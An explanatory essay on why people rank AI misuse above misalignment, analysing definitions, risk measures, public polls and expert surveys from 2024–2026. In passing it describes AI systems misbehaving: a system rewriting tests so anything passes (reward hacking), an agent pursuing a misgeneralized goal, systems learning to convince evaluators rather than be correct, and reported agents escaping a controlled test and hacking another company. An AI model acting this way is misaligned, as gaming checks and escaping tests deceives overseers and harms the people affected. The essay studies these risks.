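# Why people rank AI misuse above AI misalignment, and what evidence should change the ranking

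## What "misuse" and "misalignment" mean and what a ranking compares

In September 2026, 52% of Americans said they feared people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they feared AI agents doing so on their own, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Today's general-purpose AI systems write text and computer code, search for information and increasingly carry out long pieces of work without supervision. Researchers use "misuse" to mean people using these abilities to harm others, such as by committing fraud, hacking or building weapons. "Misalignment" means that a system works towards something its makers never intended. Governments and AI companies have limited money and staff to plan for both, so it matters which they put first. To judge the popular view that misuse should come first, readers need to know what each term covers and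 what people mean by ranking one above the other.

### The basic terms

Misuse, in the strict sense, means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a scammer might use AI to imitate a young woman's voice and beg her father for money over the phone.

Human error is harm that nobody wanted, caused by a person's mistaken instruction, careless deployment or failure to check. For example, an office manager tells an AI system to delete old customer files but types the wrong year, and the system deletes the current ones.

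Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a system to fix software so that it passes its tests, and the system instead rewrites the tests so that anything passes. This kind of misalignment, in which a system scores well by taking a shortcut its designers did not want, is called reward hacking.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, an agent told to arrange a holiday compares flights, fills in the forms and pays.

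The usual scheme, which Grace (2020) set out in *Misalignment and misuse*, sorts cases by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and in an accident nobody in charge wanted it. Grace doubted that real disasters sort so cleanly. "Wanted" is also a loose word for a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition depends on what a system tends to do, so it can be applied without settling whether the system has experiences.

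Other authors define these terms slightly differently, which matters when reading their conclusions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) counts something as misuse only if the user goes against the developer's intent. That excludes a government that trains its own model to hunt down dissidents, since developer and user are the same. The strict sense given above includes this case, as most people who fear misuse would surely want. The paper also has a category of "mistakes", in which the AI system does harm without knowing it. Its example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If somebody put the agent in charge without giving it the maintenance records, that is human error, since the agent was pursuing the goal its operators gave it.

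Two other terms overlap with these categories. Agentic risk is the risk of harm from what AI agents do on their own initiative. It differs from misalignment because a chatbot that has learned to flatter its users is misaligned but hardly an agent, and an agent that faithfully carries out a foolish order is not misaligned. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The term describes the size of an outcome, not its cause, which could be a terrorist releasing an engineered plague or a runaway machine. A survey that compares "misuse" with "existential risk" is therefore comparing a cause with a scale of damage.

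### How a system gets a goal nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They do not write its goal in directly, so if some other goal would have earned the same scores in training as the intended one, the system may end up with either.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a video game. The researchers trained an agent to cross a level from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, and reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, the only reward in the game, and in training it was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end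 of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This fix is easy, but developers have to guess beforehand which two goals the system might confuse.

Langosco and colleagues emphasize that the agent kept its skill. It ran expertly past the coin, applying that skill to the wrong goal, whereas an agent that falls into a pit in an unfamiliar level has lost its skill. They think pursuing the wrong goal may be the more dangerous failure, because a capable system can get much further with a bad goal than an inept one can. Only this kind of failure is misalignment, so an AI system that gives someone a wrong train time out of ignorance is unreliable rather than misaligned.

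Sometimes the score itself is at fault. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human evaluators meant to reward correct answers. Their feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that the answers were correct, but the answers became no more accurate.

It can be hard to tell whether a system has learned a good goal or a bad one, because both often produce identical behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that switches to a particular style of code after coming to believe that its grader prefers it. The model may be trying to get a better grade, or it may have inferred that the user also likes that style and be trying to help. The paper's remedy is to give the model beliefs under which these two explanations predict different behaviour, and then observe what it does.

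### Malice and carelessness

In ordinary speech, "misuse" has a much broader meaning. It covers both a burglar forcing a window with a chisel and a homeowner opening a paint tin with one.

Specialists still use "misuse" in its wide sense. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition doesn't require ill will. It would cover a clinic that bought a chatbot to draft letters and then let it decide which patients to see first. In older research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying on a machine so much that people stop monitoring it properly. People who misuse a machine in this sense trust it and mean well.

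The same blur appears when AI researchers describe their worries in their own words. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in 2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers by hand. They separated "malicious use" (10.6%) from "misuse" (9.9%), which they described as incorrect or inappropriate use. But their printed example of misuse warns of a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", a phrase that usually implies malice. Their example of malicious use lists "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", though a profit-hungry corporation may not intend harm. That respondent added that they feared what people would do with much less clever AI, not a superintelligence going rogue, so they were distinguishing harm caused by people from harm caused by machines, with little regard to what the people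 intended.

A ranking that puts "misuse" first may be ranking human causes first, which can give a different result from ranking each worry separately. Suppose that, of 100 people, 36 worry most about misalignment, 34 about malice and 30 about carelessness. Misalignment is the most common single worry. But if the same people can choose only between "people using AI" and "AI acting on its own", and both malice and carelessness count as people using AI, the first answer wins by 64 to 36. Some respondents may also see misalignment as a human failing, because people build and release every AI system, which would make the human answer even more likely to come first.

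The distinction between malice and mistakes matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues sort risks by who has bad intent because that determines what a developer can do about them. Against malicious users, they propose keeping dangerous abilities out of reach by vetting users, monitoring requests and protecting the model from theft. Where there is no adversary, they propose ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages. Someone who reads "misuse first" as "malice first" will spend money on stopping malicious users, when a large share of the people who worry about misuse may have been thinking of mistakes.

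### Five things a ranking can measure

People who agree on the categories may still rank them by different measures: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it would come, how far anyone could reduce it, or how little others are already doing about it.

Ranking risks by likelihood can give a different order from ranking them by expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a town has a dangerous road junction and an ageing dam. Over the next ten years, there is a 90% chance of a crash at the junction that kills two people, and a 1% chance that the dam fails and kills 2,000. The crash is 90 times as likely as the dam failure, so the junction ranks first by likelihood. But the dam's expected harm is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 deaths, about eleven times the junction's 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the dam ranks first by that measure.

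The order can change again under further assumptions. Suppose the dam has only a 0.01% chance of failing in the first five years, while the chance of a crash is the same every year. Assume also that the town can afford either traffic lights, which would remove 90% of the danger at the junction, or repairs that would remove 5% of the danger at the dam, and that the county has already agreed to pay for the lights.

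| Measure | Junction | Dam | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within ten years | 90% | 1% | Junction |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 | 2,000 | Dam |
| Expected deaths, ten years | 1.8 | 20 | Dam |
| Expected deaths, first five years | 1.4 | 0.2 | Junction |
| Expected deaths the town's budget prevents | 1.6 | 1.0 | Junction |
| The same, once the county pays for the lights | at most 0.2 | 1.0 | Dam |

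Expected harm is the standard measure in risk management, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 for it. But it is hard to apply to rare disasters. Ranking the junction first on expected harm requires believing that the dam's ten-year chance of failing is below 0.09%. Experience can show whether a figure like 90% is roughly right, but it can rarely distinguish 1% from 0.09% for something that has never happened. Loss of control over AI presents the same problem. Bengio and colleagues call it a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", so its ranking depends on a probability that nobody can estimate from past cases.

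Saeri and colleagues found that two measures ranked the same AI risks differently. They ran a Delphi study, an expert survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts rated the severity of harm from 24 AI risks and picked the three that most concerned them. Overreliance and unsafe use, the careless sort of "misuse", ranked eighth by concern and 20th by severity. The difference may come partly from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that it may also reflect things people care about that their severity scale missed.

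Those questions all covered the five years to 2030. An expert who thought misalignment would become dangerous in 2035 could therefore rate it low and still consider it the most serious risk on the list.

The study provides only weak evidence about how far the risks could be reduced, because Saeri and colleagues left the countermeasures vague and did not ask directly how tractable each risk was. The experts estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, first with business as usual and then with practical, cost-effective countermeasures. The chance fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and from about 17% to 9% for misalignment, a drop of a little under half in each case. These estimates give no reason to think either risk is easier to reduce than the other.

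The two risks also can't safely be treated as independent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI do what people intend plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that obeys its users will also obey users who are criminals. They hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Where the trade-off does exist, though, reducing the risk of misalignment increases the risk of misuse, and ranking the two risks by size doesn't show this.

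How neglected a risk is depends on how much others are already doing about it. Banks have paid to detect fraud for decades because fraud costs them money, so the first million spent on a new effort against AI-written scams may achieve less than the same sum spent on a smaller risk that nobody is working on. A question about which danger "concerns you more" doesn't specify any of the five measures, so two people who agree on every figure in the table above could give opposite answers.

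## How to read polls of the public

In a poll published on 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked American adults which concerned them more, "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". This is a forced-choice question, which asks respondents to pick one of the answers offered. Some people declined to pick either.

| Answer | Share of all adults | Share of those who chose |
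|---|---|---|
| People using AI to do harm | 52% | 61% |
| Autonomous AI agents doing harm | 33% | 39% |
| No opinion | 12% | |
| No harm to humanity (volunteered) | 2% | |

The right-hand column leaves out everyone who didn't choose, so the human answer's share there is 52 / 85 = 61%. Even if every person without an opinion had picked agents, the human answer would still have won by 52% to 45%.

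### Whether the gap could be luck

Pollsters question a sample, so their figures differ a little by chance from the figures for the whole country. In 95 samples out of 100, the result should fall within the margin of error of the true figure. The Quinnipiac University Poll had a margin of 3.3 percentage points in March 2026, with 1,397 adults, and 3.4 points in May, with 1,316. The September poll was also a national poll of adults, so 3.4 points is a fair assumption there too.

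That margin applies to a single figure, such as the 52%. The gap between two answers has a wider margin, because anyone who switches from one answer to the other lowers the first and raises the second. If m is the poll's margin and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the margin on the gap is about

2m × √(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)

For this question, the margin of error on the gap is 6.8 × √(0.85 − 0.036), or 6.1 points. The true gap is probably between 13 and 25 points, so the 19-point gap in the poll is too large to be explained by chance. This conclusion hardly depends on the margin of error assumed for the poll. The gap would be within sampling error only if the poll's margin were above 10 points, which would mean a simple random sample of fewer than 90 people.

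A bigger sample doesn't fix unclear wording, though. A criminal who sends an AI agent to break into a bank fits both of Quinnipiac's answers, since a person is using AI to do harm and an autonomous agent is doing it. An office manager who wipes the customer files by mistake fits neither well, although someone who worries mainly about such mistakes would probably pick the human answer. "Autonomous AI agents" is also narrower than misalignment, since a chatbot can be misaligned too.

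The timing of the Quinnipiac poll may have led more people to choose agents. Quinnipiac's release says the poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), which reports a mid-September poll with the polling company Ipsos, describes two of the events behind those warnings: OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, and a researcher had left Anthropic over the risk to humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development.

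These polls don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. An earlier poll that asked the same question would help settle this, but there appears to be none. Quinnipiac's March poll was also about AI, but its release reports no question asking respondents to choose between people and agents.

### What second place means

The share of Americans who take autonomous AI seriously is well above the 33%. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a total of 73%. Only 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

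At least 25% of adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival and still put human users first on the other question. Overall, 52% put human users first, and at most 27% were unconcerned about human survival or gave no answer. Even if all of that 27% put human users first, the remaining 25 points must come from people who were concerned. That is nearly half of those who put human users first, and the real share is probably higher, since some unconcerned people presumably chose agents or neither.

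The survival question doesn't specify how the threat would arise, so some of those people may have pictured a dictator with AI weapons. Still, given the answers, it is hard to describe the majority who ranked human users first as people who think AI is harmless unless someone abuses it.

A forced choice also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented in the release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others, but the poll found only that more Americans put this worry first. Suppose ten people rate both worries out of 10. Six give human users 8 and AI agents 7, and the other four give human users 4 and AI agents 9. In a forced choice, six would pick human users and four would pick AI agents, close to the actual split among those who chose. Yet the average rating is 6.4 for human users and 7.8 for AI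 agents. The published answers don't show whether Quinnipiac's respondents felt this way.

### Asking about each risk separately

Pollsters avoid this problem when they ask about each worry separately, since a respondent can then report both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the other poll from that month, a third of Americans put autonomous AI ahead of human users as a concern. Both results can be right, because people can worry about autonomous AI without ranking it first.

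Travis M.'s *Study Report*, from the website Clearer Thinking, gives more detailed ratings. In an October 2025 survey, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The three with the highest average ratings were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control. All three are mostly things people do with AI, and two are plainly misuse in the strict sense. Job losses came fourth. The two concerns closest to misalignment, superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans in essentially every field) and handing more and more control to AI, ranked lower.

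So the ratings support the popular order, but a concern's rank is a poor guide to how worried people are about it. Of the 16 concerns, all but the possibility that AI systems themselves suffer averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". Many of the averages were too close for their exact order to mean much, though the top three were clearly above everything ranked fifth or lower.

People who were more worried than average about any one of the 16 concerns also tended to be more worried about the others. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One underlying factor, which Travis M. interprets as a person's overall level of concern about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who fear scammers are, if anything, more likely than others to fear superintelligence as well, even though Quinnipiac's forced choice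 makes the two groups look like separate camps. The 403 participants came from an online recruitment service, so the correlations are a better guide to the whole country than the exact averages.

A weakness of separate ratings is that respondents can say they are worried about everything without having to rank their worries. Separate ratings can also be as ambiguous as a forced choice. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos covered 2,545 adults, with a margin of error of 2 points. According to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems. Respondents could reasonably have had either misuse or misalignment in mind, because OpenAI's own agents had done some hacking that summer.

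### Asking people to name risks themselves

Open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words, produce much smaller numbers. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then sorted the answers into categories. After weighting the sample to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change led with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events reached 25%.

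Some of the 91% of Britons who didn't name AI may still have seen it as a danger, because respondents had to think of risks themselves and could list only three. Rethink Priorities found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised concerns about it. These voters were also much less likely to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities cautiously suggests that this may have left room on their lists for AI.

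The polling company YouGov had asked Britons a similar question in 2023, but let them pick up to three threats from a list. About 17% picked AI or robots, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. But 38% picked climate change, a smaller share than named it unprompted. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two threats each, while nearly everyone in the later survey gave three, which explains part of the difference. However, picking fewer threats should have lowered every figure in YouGov's poll, so it can't explain why the AI figure was higher. Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the danger plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

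The 9% also doesn't measure fear of misalignment alone, because the category included any mention of AI or robots, whether the respondent imagined a machine out of control or a general with a drone swarm. People who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus may have written "pandemic". The survey is good evidence that extinction from AI was not foremost in most British people's minds in 2024. It doesn't show how the same people would have ranked misuse against misalignment, and it predates the events of 2026.

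### Human control as a priority

Pollsters also commonly ask what the government should do. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many wanted it to protect the country's workforce. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, so respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything.

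This result is strong evidence that the public wants protection against loss of control, but weaker evidence about how likely the public thinks loss of control is, since people can want protection against things they don't expect to happen. The phrase "under human control" may also have made respondents think of a person approving a medical decision or a military strike, which is a broader idea than stopping a system that pursues the wrong goal.

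Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the story, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. In the longer version, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he also mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI was going to land. A poll that recorded only his top concern would have included his worry about jobs and missed the rest.

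### Comparing one poll with another

Two polls can differ because of how they asked their questions, even if opinion hasn't changed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-September 2026, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. In an ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll three weeks later, 57% considered it bad for society. Public opinion probably didn't move by 18 points in three weeks. In the first poll, only 11% said the impact was positive and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer, so the question evidently gave people with mixed feelings an easy way to avoid taking sides.

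The answers on offer also affect the results of polls about halting AI. Quinnipiac gave its respondents four options in September, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. A *Politico* poll from the same month seems to show much more support for a halt. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 48% agreed that AI is now so advanced that development should pause, and mentions only one alternative, to carry on building. If those were the only options, people who wanted to slow down had to pick one of them, and many may have picked the pause. Quinnipiac's results on the choice between human users and AI agents might also have been different if it had offered "both equally".

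Poll results sometimes differ because of a few words in the question. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% disagreed. When Reuters and Ipsos set safe and responsible development against keeping a lead over other countries, the margin in favor of safety was smaller, at 73% to 23%. Rivalry with other countries may matter more to people than innovation does.

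It is easy to make the same mistake with two Quinnipiac polls. In March 2026, 80% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. A chart joining these two numbers would show worry falling by seven points, but the March question covered every sort of worry about AI, including jobs and fake videos. It is remarkable that the September figure is so close to the March one when its question was so much narrower.

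Quinnipiac repeated one question word for word. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. Both polls in a comparison have sampling error, so the margin on a change between polls with margins of 3.3 and 3.4 points is √(3.3² + 3.4²) = 4.7 points. The 11-point rise in the first year is well above that margin, but the later 2-point fall is too small to distinguish from chance. By the same test, Reuters' "new high" of 39%, up from 36% a month earlier, could easily be chance. When both polls have margins of 3 points, a change has to exceed about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

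### Evidence from other countries

Pollsters elsewhere have found similar unease about AI in general. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Australians the same question in 2024 and 2026, and the share who said the risks outweigh the benefits rose from 52% to 64%. Research Co. (2025) found in September 2025 that 50% of Canadians saw AI as a threat to humanity and 37% as an opportunity. The 50% was four points higher than in its previous survey, about as much as chance alone might produce in a sample of 1,001.

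Some of these polls are more relevant to autonomous AI. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), one in four Australians believed that AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from one in five in 2023. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign organisation, asked people to name likely causes of extinction in their own words, AI appeared in about 11% of Dutch answers and 7% of American ones, according to Rethink Priorities.

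None of these surveys asked people to choose between harm from human users and harm from autonomous AI. Quinnipiac's poll of Americans did, but there appears to be no equivalent from any other country, so it is the only forced-choice evidence for the claim that "most people" rank misuse first.

### Concern is not a probability

A poll in which 73% of people are concerned about AI threatening human survival measures how common that concern is. It doesn't measure the chance of that happening, or show that 73% of people think it likely. The worse an outcome would be, the smaller the chance that is enough to worry a sensible person. Homeowners, for example, can be very concerned about fire and pay for insurance every year while believing that their house will almost certainly never burn down.

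Surveys that ask for a number show how widely views vary. Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. A question about how concerned people are can hide this variation, because someone who answered 1% and someone who answered 50% could both describe themselves as "somewhat concerned".

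*Politico*'s September poll of over 2,000 adults asked about likelihood, unlike Quinnipiac's, but it expressed probability in words. Landymore reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who were "almost certain", while 22% saw a very small risk or none. "Moderate" could mean 10% to one person and 50% to another. Landymore's headline presents the result as an emotion, but the question didn't measure how respondents felt. Those who saw a moderate chance of disaster may have been terrified or calm about it.

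People also misread polls when they overlook a condition in the question. In an American poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, half of the respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Their answers don't measure how likely they think it is that safeguards will be missing. A respondent might put the chance of significant harm at 80% without safeguards and 5% with them, and think there is a 20% chance that developers will go without them. Her overall estimate would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%, yet she would be among the half who answered "very likely".

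## How to read surveys of experts

Two studies published in 2026 asked experts about the dangers of both AI misuse and misalignment. In both, harm that people do with AI ranked above harm from AI systems acting on their own, but the lead was large in one study and small enough to be chance in the other. The studies differ in whom they asked, what they asked, and how they sorted the risks.

### Asking researchers for their main worry

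For the larger study, O'Donovan and colleagues listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, 4,260 were included in the final data, and 3,718 answered the question about their single biggest worry. The results for that question therefore come from fewer than 4% of the people invited.

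With 3,718 answers, the margin of error on a share of about 10% is only one percentage point. The bigger risk is that the people who replied differ from those who didn't. If researchers who worry most about existential risk were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6%, not the 3.4% in the survey. They would have to be less than a third as likely to reply for their true share to reach 10.6%, the share who named malicious use. That seems too large a gap to assume without evidence, and people who think a lot about AI disasters may have been more willing than others to answer questions about AI's risks.

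The sample was also mostly academic, with 77% working in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English. Respondents were optimistic about AI. Of them, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics.

These are the main results that bear on the ranking:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
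|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Only the first row comes close to misuse in the strict sense. It is slightly too narrow, because the researchers described it as intentional harm "by members of the public or criminals", which leaves out governments. The second row is mostly human error, so adding the two rows and reporting that 20% of AI researchers worry most about misuse would wrongly include people who worry most about carelessness.

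The survey is good evidence of what AI researchers worried about in mid-2024, but much weaker evidence of what they worry about today. At that time, most people knew AI as chatbots that answered questions. The agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out long tasks by themselves, did not exist yet, and neither did the news stories about agents breaking out of tests. A researcher who ranked autonomous AI low in 2024 was judging different systems and may answer differently now.

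Like a forced choice, a question about one main worry leaves out whatever respondents would rank second. O'Donovan and colleagues report in their abstract that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks". This is correct, but it doesn't mean that the other 97% think those risks are small.

### Sorting the same answers differently

One researcher went through 10% of the answers and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and allowed each answer up to three. A worry's rank depends partly on how many categories it is split across. If half of the people who fear autonomous AI write about "alignment" and the other half about "extinction", they appear as two small groups.

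Four of the categories plausibly concern AI systems acting on their own: alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together they come to 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use, which therefore no longer looks like the clear leader. Adding a fifth category, "safety" (1.6%), which covers unspecified fears that AI is unsafe, brings the total to 12.0%.

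However, combining categories on only one side would be unfair. Fraud (0.9%) and manipulation (1.9%) are also mostly things people do on purpose, and adding them to malicious use gives 13.4%. Much of the misinformation category probably belongs there too, since the example answer describes people making fake news to influence votes.

| Categories combined | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control, existential risk | 7.4% | 4.0% |
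| Those two, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Those four, "safety" | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Malicious use alone | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Malicious use, fraud, manipulation | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| Those three, misinformation | 22.2% | 10.6% |
| Misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 16.2% | 9.9% |

The sums are upper limits because one answer could fall into several categories. For example, a person who wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" might count under both "existential risk" and "alignment and control". Adding the two shares would then count that person twice. The lower limit in the right-hand column is the share of the largest category, which would be the combined share if every answer in the smaller categories were also in the largest one.

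The paper's figures give a rough idea of how much double counting there is. The category shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had nearly 1.4 labels. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of four categories: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Those four shares add up to 26.8%, so about two points are double counting. If the categories on autonomous AI overlapped to the same degree, their combined share would fall from 10.4% to a little under 10%. They may well overlap more, since fears about control and fears about extinction often go together.

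It is also unclear what belongs in each group. The example answer for "advanced AI" reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses a worry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The example for alignment and control is about making important decisions with AI without knowing whether it shares people's interests, which could equally describe a careless deployment. Some people whose answers were put in other groups may have had misalignment in mind, such as those who complained that nobody understands how AI systems reach their conclusions. The 12.0% is therefore an upper limit on how many people gave answers with these labels, and more people than that may fear misalignment.

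Malicious use still leads under most reasonable ways of sorting the answers. It falls behind only if one defines the autonomous group as broadly as possible and the malicious group as narrowly as possible. But the lead ranges from about three to one, if one compares malicious use with existential risk alone, to almost nothing. Sorting hardly affects a broader comparison: nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI, with or without malice, about twice as many as could have concerned AI acting on its own.

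### The link with belief in general AI

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that it is, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%.

Someone who thinks AI will remain a limited tool has little reason to fear losing control of it, and good reason to be annoyed by people who exaggerate what it can do. So part of the disagreement about misuse and misalignment may be a disagreement about how capable AI will become. Evidence that AI is improving quickly should then make some researchers worry more about misalignment, even if it doesn't show what goals AI systems have.

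But the survey doesn't show that one belief causes the other. People who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5% compared with 2%), which has no obvious connection to how capable AI will become. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. And belief in AGI explains only a small part of the ranking. Even if 5% of the believers named existential risk and another 5% named alignment, nine in ten named something else as their main worry.

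### Asking risk specialists for probabilities

The other study, by Saeri and colleagues, surveyed specialists in what could go wrong with AI. To join the panel, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Nearly all 272 had the work experience. About 45% of those who named their type of employer worked at universities, while only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the panel included risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers, and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

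Some recruits came through direct invitations and colleagues' recommendations. Of the 826 people the researchers approached in these ways, 163 completed the survey. Other recruits signed up through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The Delphi study ran in three rounds, from September to November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

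The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the 24 risks, first under business as usual and then with countermeasures. The last column gives the share of all experts who chose each risk as one of their top three concerns.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With countermeasures | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
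| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 18% |

The 18% for misalignment comes from a PPC Land news article, *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, which names fraud as the experts' top concern when it was weapons and cyberattacks. That error makes this figure less certain than the others in the column. If the 18% is right, misalignment was a fairly common concern, since experts choosing up to three of the 24 risks at random would have picked each one about 12.5% of the time.

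If we use weapons and cyberattacks to represent misuse, misuse ranks ahead of misalignment on both measures, but the gap in the chance of catastrophe is only about four percentage points. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, or about six points either way. If the interval for misalignment is similar to the one for dangerous capabilities, which about as many experts rated, the margin of error on the gap is roughly eight points. That is larger than the gap itself, so the study doesn't show that experts as a whole think AI-assisted attacks are more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe.

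The two risks also had different raters. On the panel, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, and many probably claimed only one. Experts in a danger may know it best, but people also tend to choose a field because they think it matters. Weapons had a clearer lead in the column for top concerns, which avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list.

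### A category that belongs to both sides

Experts in the study gave the highest chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities". The definition they read describes AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking, designing weapons and copying themselves, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunctions. The result therefore can't be counted as fear of misuse or misalignment alone.

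For example, suppose an AI system can break into a hospital's computers. A criminal could tell it to do so for ransom, or it could do so unprompted because the hospital's records would help it finish a research task. The system's owner could reduce both dangers by removing that ability, without deciding which danger was bigger.

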